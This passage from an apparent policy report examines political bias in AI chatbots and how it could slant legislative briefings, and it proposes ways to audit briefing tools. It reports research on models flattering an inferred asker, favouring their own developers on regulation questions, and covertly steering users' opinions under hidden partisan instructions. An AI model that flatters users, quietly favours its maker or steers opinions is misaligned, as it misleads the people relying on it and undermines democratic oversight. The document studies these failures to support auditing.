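The study doesn't show what in the later training caused the shift. The people who rated answers may have leaned left, or they may have liked a tone that happens to be more common on the left.

A government can influence a model through its training text without ever contacting the developer. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes research by American academics, who found US-built models vulnerable to this in languages where governments have influenced the available text. In English, ChatGPT said that China is not generally considered a democracy, but it gave a different answer in Chinese. A legislature that works in a language with little independent press may therefore get a worse briefing than an English-speaking one using the same product.

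Someone who controls a model's training could also add a slant deliberately and hide it, so that ordinary questions would not reveal it.

### How researchers measure political lean

One common method compares a model's opinions with party positions. Before each German election, a public agency publishes the Wahl-O-Mat, an online quiz that shows voters which parties agree with them. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) put the quiz's 38 statements to seven open models and calculated how far each model agreed with each party. It then gave the parties imaginary parliamentary seats in proportion to that agreement and averaged the seats' positions on a scale from −1 for the Left Party to +1 for the far-right AfD.

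Suppose a model's agreement is 70% with the Left Party, 65% with the Social Democrats, 65% with the Greens, 45% with the Christian Democrats and 35% with the AfD. Its score is

(−1 × 70 − 0.5 × 65 + 0 × 65 + 0.5 × 45 + 1 × 35) / 280 ≈ −0.16,

or 16% left of centre. The real scores averaged 9% left for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for the largest. But the largest group contained only two models, both from Meta. The scale is also odd. It follows the seating plan of the German parliament, which puts the Greens in the middle, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would count as perfectly centrist.

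Faulborn and colleagues found that model size made little difference to slant, but the largest open model they tested had 40 billion parameters, so both studies could be right. They placed GPT-4 close to the centre and the most left-leaning models about halfway to the left end of the scale. The German study calculated its scale differently, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

Faulborn and colleagues also used a stricter method, in which they gave 11 models each statement in its original form, reworded and reversed, with ten different openings, and collected 88,110 answers. A model that agreed with both a statement and its opposite counted as neutral. The statements came from the World Values Survey, an established academic survey, and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that many earlier studies had used. GPT-3.5 appeared further left on the quiz than on the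 survey.

Wording explains some of these differences. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support, which sounds conservative, but it also agreed that government should do more to ensure everyone is provided for. A questionnaire with only one of those statements would give a misleading result. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found a similar problem with questions about wars, where prompts built from a fixed template produced answers further from neutral than prompts written by a language model.

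Some of the slant these tests measure may be a response to who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, compared six models' answers with those of Democrats and Republicans in American surveys. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time. This fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

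Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that models treat an unidentified asker as a left-leaning academic. When they asked the models to describe that asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. The models also predicted 75% of the time that the asker wanted the Democratic answer. These predictions may not reflect what produced the answers, so the evidence is suggestive at best. A staffer's request for a briefing memo doesn't look like a survey, so it may produce a different default.

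Newer models differ a good deal from one another. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested several for The Washington Post with over two dozen political questions and a 30-word limit per answer. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. Gemini gave both sides in over 90% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

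OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that the word limit gave Claude less room than it normally has to add context. The limit probably did make answers more one-sided, but it was the same for every model, and Gemini's answers still covered both sides. Covering both sides isn't always a virtue, though, and Gemini did so even on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

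Schaul took the questions from a study in which 10,000 Americans rated how slanted chatbots' answers seemed. People preferred neutral answers even over answers that matched their own party's views. Raters can notice loaded language, but they can't mark an answer down for omitting a fact they have never heard of.

All these tests measure opinions, and a lean in opinions may not carry over to a summary of a pensions bill, but it could affect which sources a briefing cites. MRC Free Speech America's *Color Me Shocked* (2025), an article on a conservative site, reports a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a right-of-centre think tank, in which five chatbots rated left-of-centre think tanks above right-of-centre ones for objectivity and research quality. The ratings alone can't show that the chatbots were wrong, but a tool that rates one group of think tanks higher will probably cite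 that group more.

### Instructions from the company

The best-documented changes to a chatbot's politics involve Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) recounts that in 2025 xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to Grok's system prompt that targeted sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In another case, after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates (Here & Now, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

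In July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

Because single answers could be flukes, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive system prompts that xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. They found that xAI could change Grok's politics within days, but not precisely. By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, as FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes.

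One instruction that shifted Grok's answers to the political right was to be "politically incorrect". *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a version from Grok 4's prompt, which allows politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". The wording sounds even-handed, and a staffer who read it beforehand probably wouldn't have expected it to change answers about the economy. Publishing a system prompt therefore isn't enough to reveal its effects.

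The Times could test Grok by repeating its questions only because it had the old prompts. xAI changed the prompt again on July 12, telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026).

Changes in training are harder to trace. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers on abortion changed substantially between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, but outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change.

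There is less evidence that government pressure has changed chatbots' answers. President Trump signed an order requiring AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and some Democrats fear that the order will tilt the models to the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. Pressure could still affect answers in ways that are hard to trace. PBS reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested chatbots itself but couldn't determine what caused their responses. The board suggested biased training data and companies' caution about liability as possible causes.

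### Five models and the Japanese Communist Party

Retrieval can produce a slant that nobody at the AI company chose. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested five models in the last week of Japan's February 2026 election campaign. They submitted 36,300 requests, each giving an invented voter's sex and region and, in most cases, the voter's opinion on one policy. Each model had to search the web and recommend one of eleven parties.

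Left-leaning opinions led all five models to favour the Japanese Communist Party (JCP). When a voter opposed amending the constitution, the chance of a JCP recommendation rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, although two smaller parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, also opposed amendment. When a voter wanted closer ties with China, JCP recommendations rose by 60 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and 42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the JCP had taken neither side on the issue in a newspaper's questionnaire and the Social Democrats had clearly favoured closer ties.

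When voters gave no opinion, three of the models recommended the governing Liberal Democrats 41–50% of the time, and four of the five almost never chose the JCP. The models responded to what voters wanted, but when several parties fitted, they kept choosing the same one, which a simpler test would have missed. A briefing tool could likewise suggest the same workable scheme to every member who wants cleaner air and never mention two others that would also work.

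Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources the models could access. The JCP's website is fully open and includes a party newspaper, Akahata, which looks like any other news site. Major Japanese newspapers try to block AI companies' software from reading their sites. The JCP's site was among the most cited, and the models sometimes classified party pages as news.

Their own results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The version of Grok that searched only the web drew mainly on national newspapers in 48% of its answers, but a voter's opposition to amending the constitution still raised its JCP recommendations by 97 points. The pattern also survived without web search. In March, Miyazaki and Hall tested newer models both ways and measured how much left-leaning opinions raised the chance of a JCP recommendation:

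| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

For two of the older models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the effect weakened substantially without search. The JCP's open website may also have supplied training text, so the models could have absorbed the same imbalance during training. Researchers could measure the effect of search more directly by blocking only the JCP's site.

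Even so, a briefing tool that searches the web is likely to have a similar problem. Lobby groups want people to read their reports and usually publish them free, while newspapers and many journals rely on subscribers. Suppose there are ten good sources on crop insurance, four from insurers and six independent. If all four insurers' reports are free but only two of the independent ones are, insurers produced 40% of the sources but 67% of those the tool can read. Even a fair summary of those six documents would lean towards the insurers.

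The Japanese results show that turning off web search wouldn't reliably remove the slant, and it would leave the tool without current information. Access to subscription sources would be more useful, because it would change the mix of material the tool can use.

Outsiders can exploit this without access to the chatbot. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* predicts that political actors will start tailoring their communications to AI. There is no sign that the JCP built its website for that purpose, but a lobby group could copy the approach cheaply. This would be easier because research tools tend to trust misleading claims that look like academic papers.

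Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study of four chatbots, which found that 90% of their answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". Nearly 36% contained a factual error, but the 90% figure combines all three kinds of failure, so it is hard to say how common poor source selection is.

### When the bill regulates the company

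A lawmaker who asks a chatbot about an AI bill may be using a product made by a company the bill would regulate. Few researchers have tested whether this affects the answer, and the two closest studies didn't use bills.

Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven companies 25 kinds of question about 206 negative news stories involving those companies. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was. Because some stories are worse than others, Finke and Casper compared each company's models with those of the other companies. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, xAI's models might score 0.55 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on the rest, while other companies' models score 0.40 and 0.50. The bias in xAI's models would then be (0.55 − 0.50) − (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.15.

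They found a bias of about that size for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI, and no clear bias for Google, Meta or Alibaba. At each of the four companies with a bias, the newest and most capable model was the least biased. This could mean that the problem is shrinking, or that newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

One of the 25 questions asked whether a story about a company was a reason to regulate it more. When the story alleged that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered no and added that "regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic". Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was unusually favourable.

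Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested a situation closer to a briefing. A fictional user had an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job to make it more meaningful. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user already worked there. The model's summaries also made the paper sound more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic.

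A staffer who looked up the paper would find that it exists and roughly matches the summary. The bias is visible only when many answers are compared. Claude did mention a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when Anthropic made the offer, while most of the other models almost never mentioned one. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards OpenAI in this test, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. But Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the comparison is probably unfair to Anthropic.

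Neither study establishes why models favour their makers. Finke and Casper suggest that a company may cause this intentionally or by accident (for example, by training a model on its employees' writing), or that the model may develop the tendency without any such influence. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models from steering users through "selective emphasis", so a model that favours OpenAI in this way would violate the company's own policy.

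If a bill affects only one AI company, an office can also ask a rival's model, although the rival may gain from the bill. Asking a rival's model is much less useful when a bill would regulate every major developer, because they all have a similar interest in it. Finke and Casper's method wouldn't detect a bias that the whole industry shared. If every model were 0.1 too favorable to every AI company, the differences would cancel out and the measured bias would be zero. Researchers would need to compare AI briefings on such a bill with briefings by analysts who have no stake in the industry, and no published study seems to have done so.

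## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

Researchers have tested how readily people follow a machine's advice and how much a slanted chatbot can change their opinions. Some experiments found large effects and others found none. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether people could see contrary evidence and whether the researchers had told the chatbot to take a side.

### A score that contradicts other evidence

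In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked Dutch participants to act as members of a school board that had three new teachers and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

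The lowest score always belonged to a teacher with a good or mixed evaluation, never to the one with the worst evaluation. Anyone who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher was therefore following the score despite visible evidence against it. Few people did:

| Participants | Followed an algorithm's score | Followed consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
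| 1,345 civil servants | about 5% | about 8% |

The differences among citizens could easily be due to chance, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias, by which they mean deferring more to an algorithm than to equivalent human advice.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. The lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch surname for others. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 8.6% dismissed the one with the Dutch surname. This suggests selective adherence, whoever produced the score, but the evidence is fairly weak because a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8%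 of the time.

The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. They took the survey in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax officials wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud. An algorithm that used nationality had helped select the families. A third of the civil servants named this case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Those who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms showed no clear difference in trust between the algorithm and the consultants. The civil servants' caution may therefore have been a reaction to the scandal, and it could fade.

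These experiments put the contrary evidence in the same table as the score. A staffer who reads a summary of the lead-pipe bill doesn't see the missing grant listed beside it. The Dutch results suggest that people will overrule a machine when they already have a good reason to, but they can't show whether people would look for one.

### Which mistakes people catch

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less reassuring. It finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, although its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. One of its main examples is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 2,784 online workers. The workers used tables from company reports to check statements about greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact written the statements and planted errors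 in some of them.

To reject a statement, half the workers only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right figure. Those who had to type the figure let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct statements, so their overall accuracy was no worse. The trial shows that extra effort discourages people from challenging an AI system. It did not compare AI advice with human advice, so it can't show whether the same people would have challenged a colleague more often.

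The results by type of error are more useful for judging AI briefings. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Some of that gap must reflect the difficulty of the rules, which people would also misapply without AI. But an aide checking a memo on a transit pass may likewise catch a wrong date and miss that the "total cost" leaves out what local governments will pay.

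Beck and colleagues also tested what might make people more careful. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect. Workers who saw three wrong statements at the start were no better at catching later errors than those who saw three right ones. But among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

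Expertise also seems to reduce automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't had all tested experts on tasks that suited their expertise. Five of the nine that did had used online workers who had no stake in the outcome and were paid to work fast. A committee's transport specialist reading a transport memo is much like the experts. A second-year aide who has to explain a pensions bill by morning has a stake in getting it right, but may know little more about pensions than the online workers would.

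### Military cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

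In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups rejected correct AI advice much more often, in about 45% of trials. An office that worries only about trusting a chatbot too much could overlook the mistakes that come from ignoring correct advice.

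Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they did not assign anyone to receive it. The cadets were also better at the task before the experiment began. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove their advantage, however. The public had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI chatbots became common in between.

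The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI system made almost no difference to them. The public barely responded to either detail. Legislative staff would benefit from considering testing as the cadets did, but they rarely have a comparable description of how well a chatbot briefs on subjects such as pensions or water.

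The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. If congressional staff follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could turn some sceptics into people who rely on AI too much.

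### Chatbots with instructions to take a side

Deciding how much to spend on schools depends partly on values, unlike identifying an aircraft, which has a right answer. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants showed their first plan to a chatbot, exchanged at least three messages with it and then submitted a final plan. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to respond as a liberal or a conservative would.

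The largest average shifts, in percentage points of the budget, occurred when the chatbot's politics were opposed to the participant's:

| Participant and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with a conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with a liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

If the city had $100 million to spend, the average Democrat would have taken $5.7 million away from education after a short conversation. These figures compare each person's final plan with their first, so some of the change might have occurred with any chatbot. But in both rows, the change in education differed significantly from the change among people who used a neutral chatbot.

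The slanted chatbots differed from the neutral one mainly in framing. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about equity and vulnerable residents. Their persuasive techniques were not noticeably different from those of the neutral chatbot.

Among the people who used a slanted chatbot, 54% recognised afterwards that it was biased, and their answers shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. This is only limited evidence that recognising bias doesn't protect people from it. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference. They also asked about bias only after both tasks, so some people may not have thought about it until then. People who said they knew more about AI than average seemed to shift less, but only in a few of the comparisons.

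The budget task left participants open to influence, since they had to ask the chatbot for feedback and 48% asked for its opinion. In a second task, which was closer to a briefing, participants asked about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve) and the Lacey Act (a wildlife law from 1900). About 81% began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% wanted the chatbot's opinion. Their views still shifted in several of the comparisons. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more favourable to the conservative proposals, and both parties became less favourable to the liberal ones.

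All of these chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old. A current model might be more persuasive, or it might be less likely to follow a hidden instruction to be partisan. The experiment shows that a slanted chatbot can influence committed partisans, but its 5.7-point result is not a good estimate of the effect of today's products.

### Suggestions that appear while people write

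Staff also use AI to draft speeches and letters, which can affect what they think. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those who used a writing assistant that favoured one answer were twice as likely as those without the assistant to write in support of that answer, and more likely to report afterwards that they agreed with it.

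*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., *Science Advances*, March 2026) describes a larger study. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. When a participant began a sentence with "In my view", the AI writing assistant might complete it with the argument that the death penalty violates the US Constitution.

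According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased auto-complete suggestions from an AI assistant ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. This was true even of people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had AI help considered the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

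The assistant also had a stronger effect on people than reading the same suggestions as text. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the difference to people working the assistant's views into their own writing. An aide may therefore be more open to influence when drafting a member's speech with AI than when reading an AI memo. Rules that treat drafting as clerical work would not address this risk. Mor Naaman, the study's senior author, writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI so that he at least knows where his ideas came from.

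### When warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned people about the assistant's bias, either before or after they used it, but the warnings did not reduce its influence.

Other experiments have had more success. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from a biased AI system. Giving people the system's error rate reduced their mistakes in the first experiment, and a general warning reduced them in the second. In the third, people given a general warning still followed the AI's wrong suggestions during the task, but were less likely to repeat its bias when they later worked alone.

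In the winter of 2025–26, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested a warning about political bias on 2,144 Americans. Each participant discussed an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists with ChatGPT, which had been told to change their mind without saying anything untrue. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, and this made it less persuasive to them.

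These results may be compatible. People who classify items can look at each one again and decide whether the AI was right. Someone writing about the death penalty can't check the AI's suggestions this way, and a warning that the AI is biased doesn't show which sentence to distrust. Telling people which party the AI favours is more useful, because they then know in which direction to correct.

Warnings can also do harm. In the economics experiment, the chatbot truthfully presented the view of most economists, so the people who resisted it were ignoring good advice. A label that made staff distrust every briefing equally might reduce steering, but it would also make them less willing to accept an accurate finding that their party dislikes.

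Readers' impressions of bias are a poor substitute for warnings. In a study published in Science in March 2026 and reported by The Transmitter, participants trusted sycophantic answers more than others and were more willing to return to the models that gave them. They often called those models "objective" or "fair". An office that asked staff which briefing tool seemed most balanced could end up choosing the most sycophantic one.

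### Chatbots without instructions to take a side

Most people who consult a chatbot use one that nobody has told to argue for a party. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether such instructions make a difference. They asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, a participant either answered straight away or first spent three minutes talking to a chatbot. Some chatbots had hidden instructions to argue for one side, while others were told only to stay on the topic and behave naturally. For both kinds, the researchers chose models whose answers to survey questions leaned clearly left or right on that subject.

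The chatbots told to argue moved people's views by 10.6 percentage points more than the natural ones did. The natural ones had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. A chatbot told to present both sides didn't move people's views either.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a model's ordinary political lean will influence its users' views. One likely explanation is that a lean that appears when a model has to answer "support" or "oppose" often disappears when it explains an issue. Aldahoul and colleagues also asked several models real political questions from ChatGPT users, and AI judges classed most of the answers as neutral. A legislature should probably worry more about who can write a tool's system prompt than about how the model scores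 on a political quiz.

The result may not extend to subjects that people know little about. Most Americans already have a view on gun control, and a three-minute conversation is unlikely to change it unless the chatbot argues for one side. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, even the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position on two lesser-known subjects, the Lacey Act and multifamily housing. That experiment had no group without a chatbot, so people may have learned what the policies do and liked them. The experiment still suggests that an ordinary chatbot can influence opinions that people have just begun to form.

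The chatbots in Aldahoul and colleagues' study also answered whatever people chose to ask, so the study did not test what happens when a briefing omits an option the reader has never heard of.

An aide who doesn't ask a chatbot will probably search the web, so a chatbot's influence also has to be compared with that of other sources. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In their main trial, 1,147 people in Britain researched topics such as immigration and climate change with a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, and the changes were almost the same size in each group. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, and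 the search engine users took about 20.

Researching a topic also made people somewhat more progressive, by similar amounts whichever tool they used. In a test of chatbot users alone, the chatbot might have appeared to cause this shift. The trial used short sessions with models from 2024, most of which could not search the web as current ones do. Still, it gives no reason to think that ordinary chatbots make people worse informed than searching does.

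In a separate trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues gave some chatbots hidden instructions to persuade users or to flatter them. These chatbots had the same effect on users' knowledge as an ordinary chatbot. This result seems to conflict with the large effects Aldahoul and colleagues found, but averaging may explain some of the difference. The persuasive chatbots argued for a side chosen at random, and the flattering ones supported whatever the user already believed. The main comparison would miss an effect that pushed believers and doubters further apart without changing the average.

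### What carries over to legislators

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gave elected legislators or their aides AI advice and measured the effect on their judgment, though one may exist in the political science journals. Lucau and Voicu used real parliamentary bills but tested only the models. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on Dutch civil servants and West Point cadets, but neither group was judging legislation.

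Party loyalty should protect legislators from being swayed by AI on well-known issues. A member who has campaigned against gun control for ten years would risk a lot politically by changing sides, whatever a chatbot argued. Aldahoul and colleagues found some support for this among ordinary voters, who changed their views less when a chatbot argued against their own party. But the researchers had predicted no such difference and their pilot results had leaned the opposite way, so they want to see the result replicated. Fisher and colleagues, however, found that chatbots could quite easily shift people's views against their party.

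Parties take no position on most of what a legislature decides, and voters are unlikely to ask whether a member exempted water companies with fewer than 3,000 customers or fewer than 10,000. On such details, a member is in much the same position as a participant who asks what the Lacey Act is. General political experience may not help much, since people in Aldahoul and colleagues' study who followed politics closely and read widely were not clearly harder to persuade than others. Knowing the specific subject probably offers more protection, as it did for the experts in the automation-bias studies.

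The clearest difference between the persuasion experiments and a legislature is that participants heard only from the chatbot, whereas a member may also hear from a committee specialist, a lobbyist and a colleague. If a member gives equal weight to three advisers and only one of them has used the slanted chatbot, a shift of 5.7 points shrinks to 1.9. If two have used it, the shift is 3.8 points, and if all three have, it is the full 5.7. The laboratory figures are therefore likely to be too high for a member with independent advisers, but less so for one whose advisers rely on the same chatbot.

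Beck and colleagues cite research in which people stuck more closely to an AI system's first suggestion when they had less time to decide. In the Dutch experiments, participants readily overruled the score because they had the personnel officer's evaluation in front of them. A lawmaker who hears a good objection to an AI system's advice before a vote will probably use it too, but on a busy day may not hear one in time.

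Aldahoul and colleagues measured opinions immediately after a single conversation, and they expect the effects to fade, as those of campaign advertisements usually do within days or weeks. An effect that fades this quickly may be gone by election day if people saw the advertisement a month earlier, but a lawmaker may vote the morning after reading a briefing. An office that uses the same tool every week could also renew the effect before it wears off, although nobody has yet tested this.

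The experiments also measured effects only on the person who used the chatbot. In a legislature, that person is often an aide, who rewrites the answer as a memo for the member. The member then receives the advice from a trusted colleague and may not know that AI was involved. The aide might correct a slant in the answer, or might make it more persuasive by removing clumsy phrases that would have shown it came from a chatbot.

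## How a legislature could test an AI briefing tool

A legislature can test AI briefings without running experiments on its members. It should test a tool before offices start to rely on it and again whenever the supplier changes it. Testers should use the finished product, with its system prompt, memory and document search in place, because each of these can introduce a slant that the underlying model doesn't have.

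### Questions from real offices

Testers could ask 60 offices, drawn from every party, for the last five questions each office put to a chatbot or a research service, for a total of 300 questions. Researchers who write their own test questions tend to choose famous controversies such as abortion, while offices also ask about crop insurance and water pipes. Testers should remove members' names, since a question can reveal what a member is planning, but keep the original wording, because they also need to test how the tool responds to loaded wording.

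Helming and Marsh would leave out of the sample a request to copy figures from documents into a table, because it gives a chatbot little room to choose whose interests matter or which options to list. Offices will probably hold back their most sensitive questions, so testers should add some of their own about bills in which the supplier or a major lobby has a stake. Testers should also keep some of the test questions secret, or a supplier could tune the tool to them.

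### How many swap tests are enough

Testers need a separate series of swap tests for each kind of detail: the asker's party, loaded terms such as "estate tax" and "death tax", and the name attached to an argument. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had a language model propose pairs of loaded terms, then reviewed the pairs themselves. A legislature could have staff from opposing parties do this review. Each version of a question should go into a fresh conversation so that the first answer can't influence the second.

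The closed models in that study changed sides in 4.2% of pairs when only the loaded terms changed. If a briefing tool did the same, the chance of finding no reversals in 20 independent pairs would be 0.958²⁰, or about 42%. A tester would need 70 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Rarer faults need far more:

| True share of pairs that reverse | Chance of finding none in 20 pairs | In 100 pairs | In 300 pairs |
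|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 42% | 1% | less than 0.1% |
| 1.2% | 79% | 30% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

If testers find no reversals in 300 independent pairs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, because a tool with a 1% rate would produce no reversals only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If they find none in a sample of another size, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs.

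This works only if the pairs are independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions also make 300 pairs, but if all ten versions of a question produce the same result, the testers have only 30 independent pieces of evidence and can conclude only that the rate is below about 10%.

Some answers will reverse by chance, so testers should also send some questions twice unchanged to see how often this happens. The direction of the reversals also helps testers judge whether chance explains them. Suppose 12 of 300 pairs reverse when the asker's party changes, and in 11 of them the answer moves towards the asker's party. If chance alone were responsible, at least 11 of the 12 would go that way only about 0.3% of the time.

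Reading three series of 300 pairs, at 15 minutes a pair, would take one person 225 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work.

### Citations, missing arguments and agency briefs

To find a fixed slant, testers also have to check what each briefing contains. For every citation, a reader should look up the source and record whether it exists, whether it supports the exact claim, and whether it contains important contrary findings. Suppose a briefing cites a study to show that traffic fell 20% after a city introduced a congestion charge, but omits the study's finding that traffic had recovered five years later. The citation is real and supports the claim, so a reader would notice the omission only by looking for contrary findings.

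Partisans are in a good position to notice missing arguments if they write down what they expect before reading the briefing. Two people who support a bill and two who oppose it could each list their side's three best arguments. A subject specialist would strike out any that depend on a false claim. The partisans would then mark whether the briefing includes each remaining argument in a form they would accept. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a similar goal for the company's chatbot, which should describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support.

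Political opponents can agree that an answer is slanted. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in chatbots' answers on contentious topics.

The sample should include bills from each party. If a tool includes 80% of supporters' arguments and 60% of opponents' arguments on both parties' bills, it favours whichever party wrote the bill. If it includes a larger share of supporters' arguments on one party's bills and a larger share of opponents' arguments on the other's, it favours the first party.

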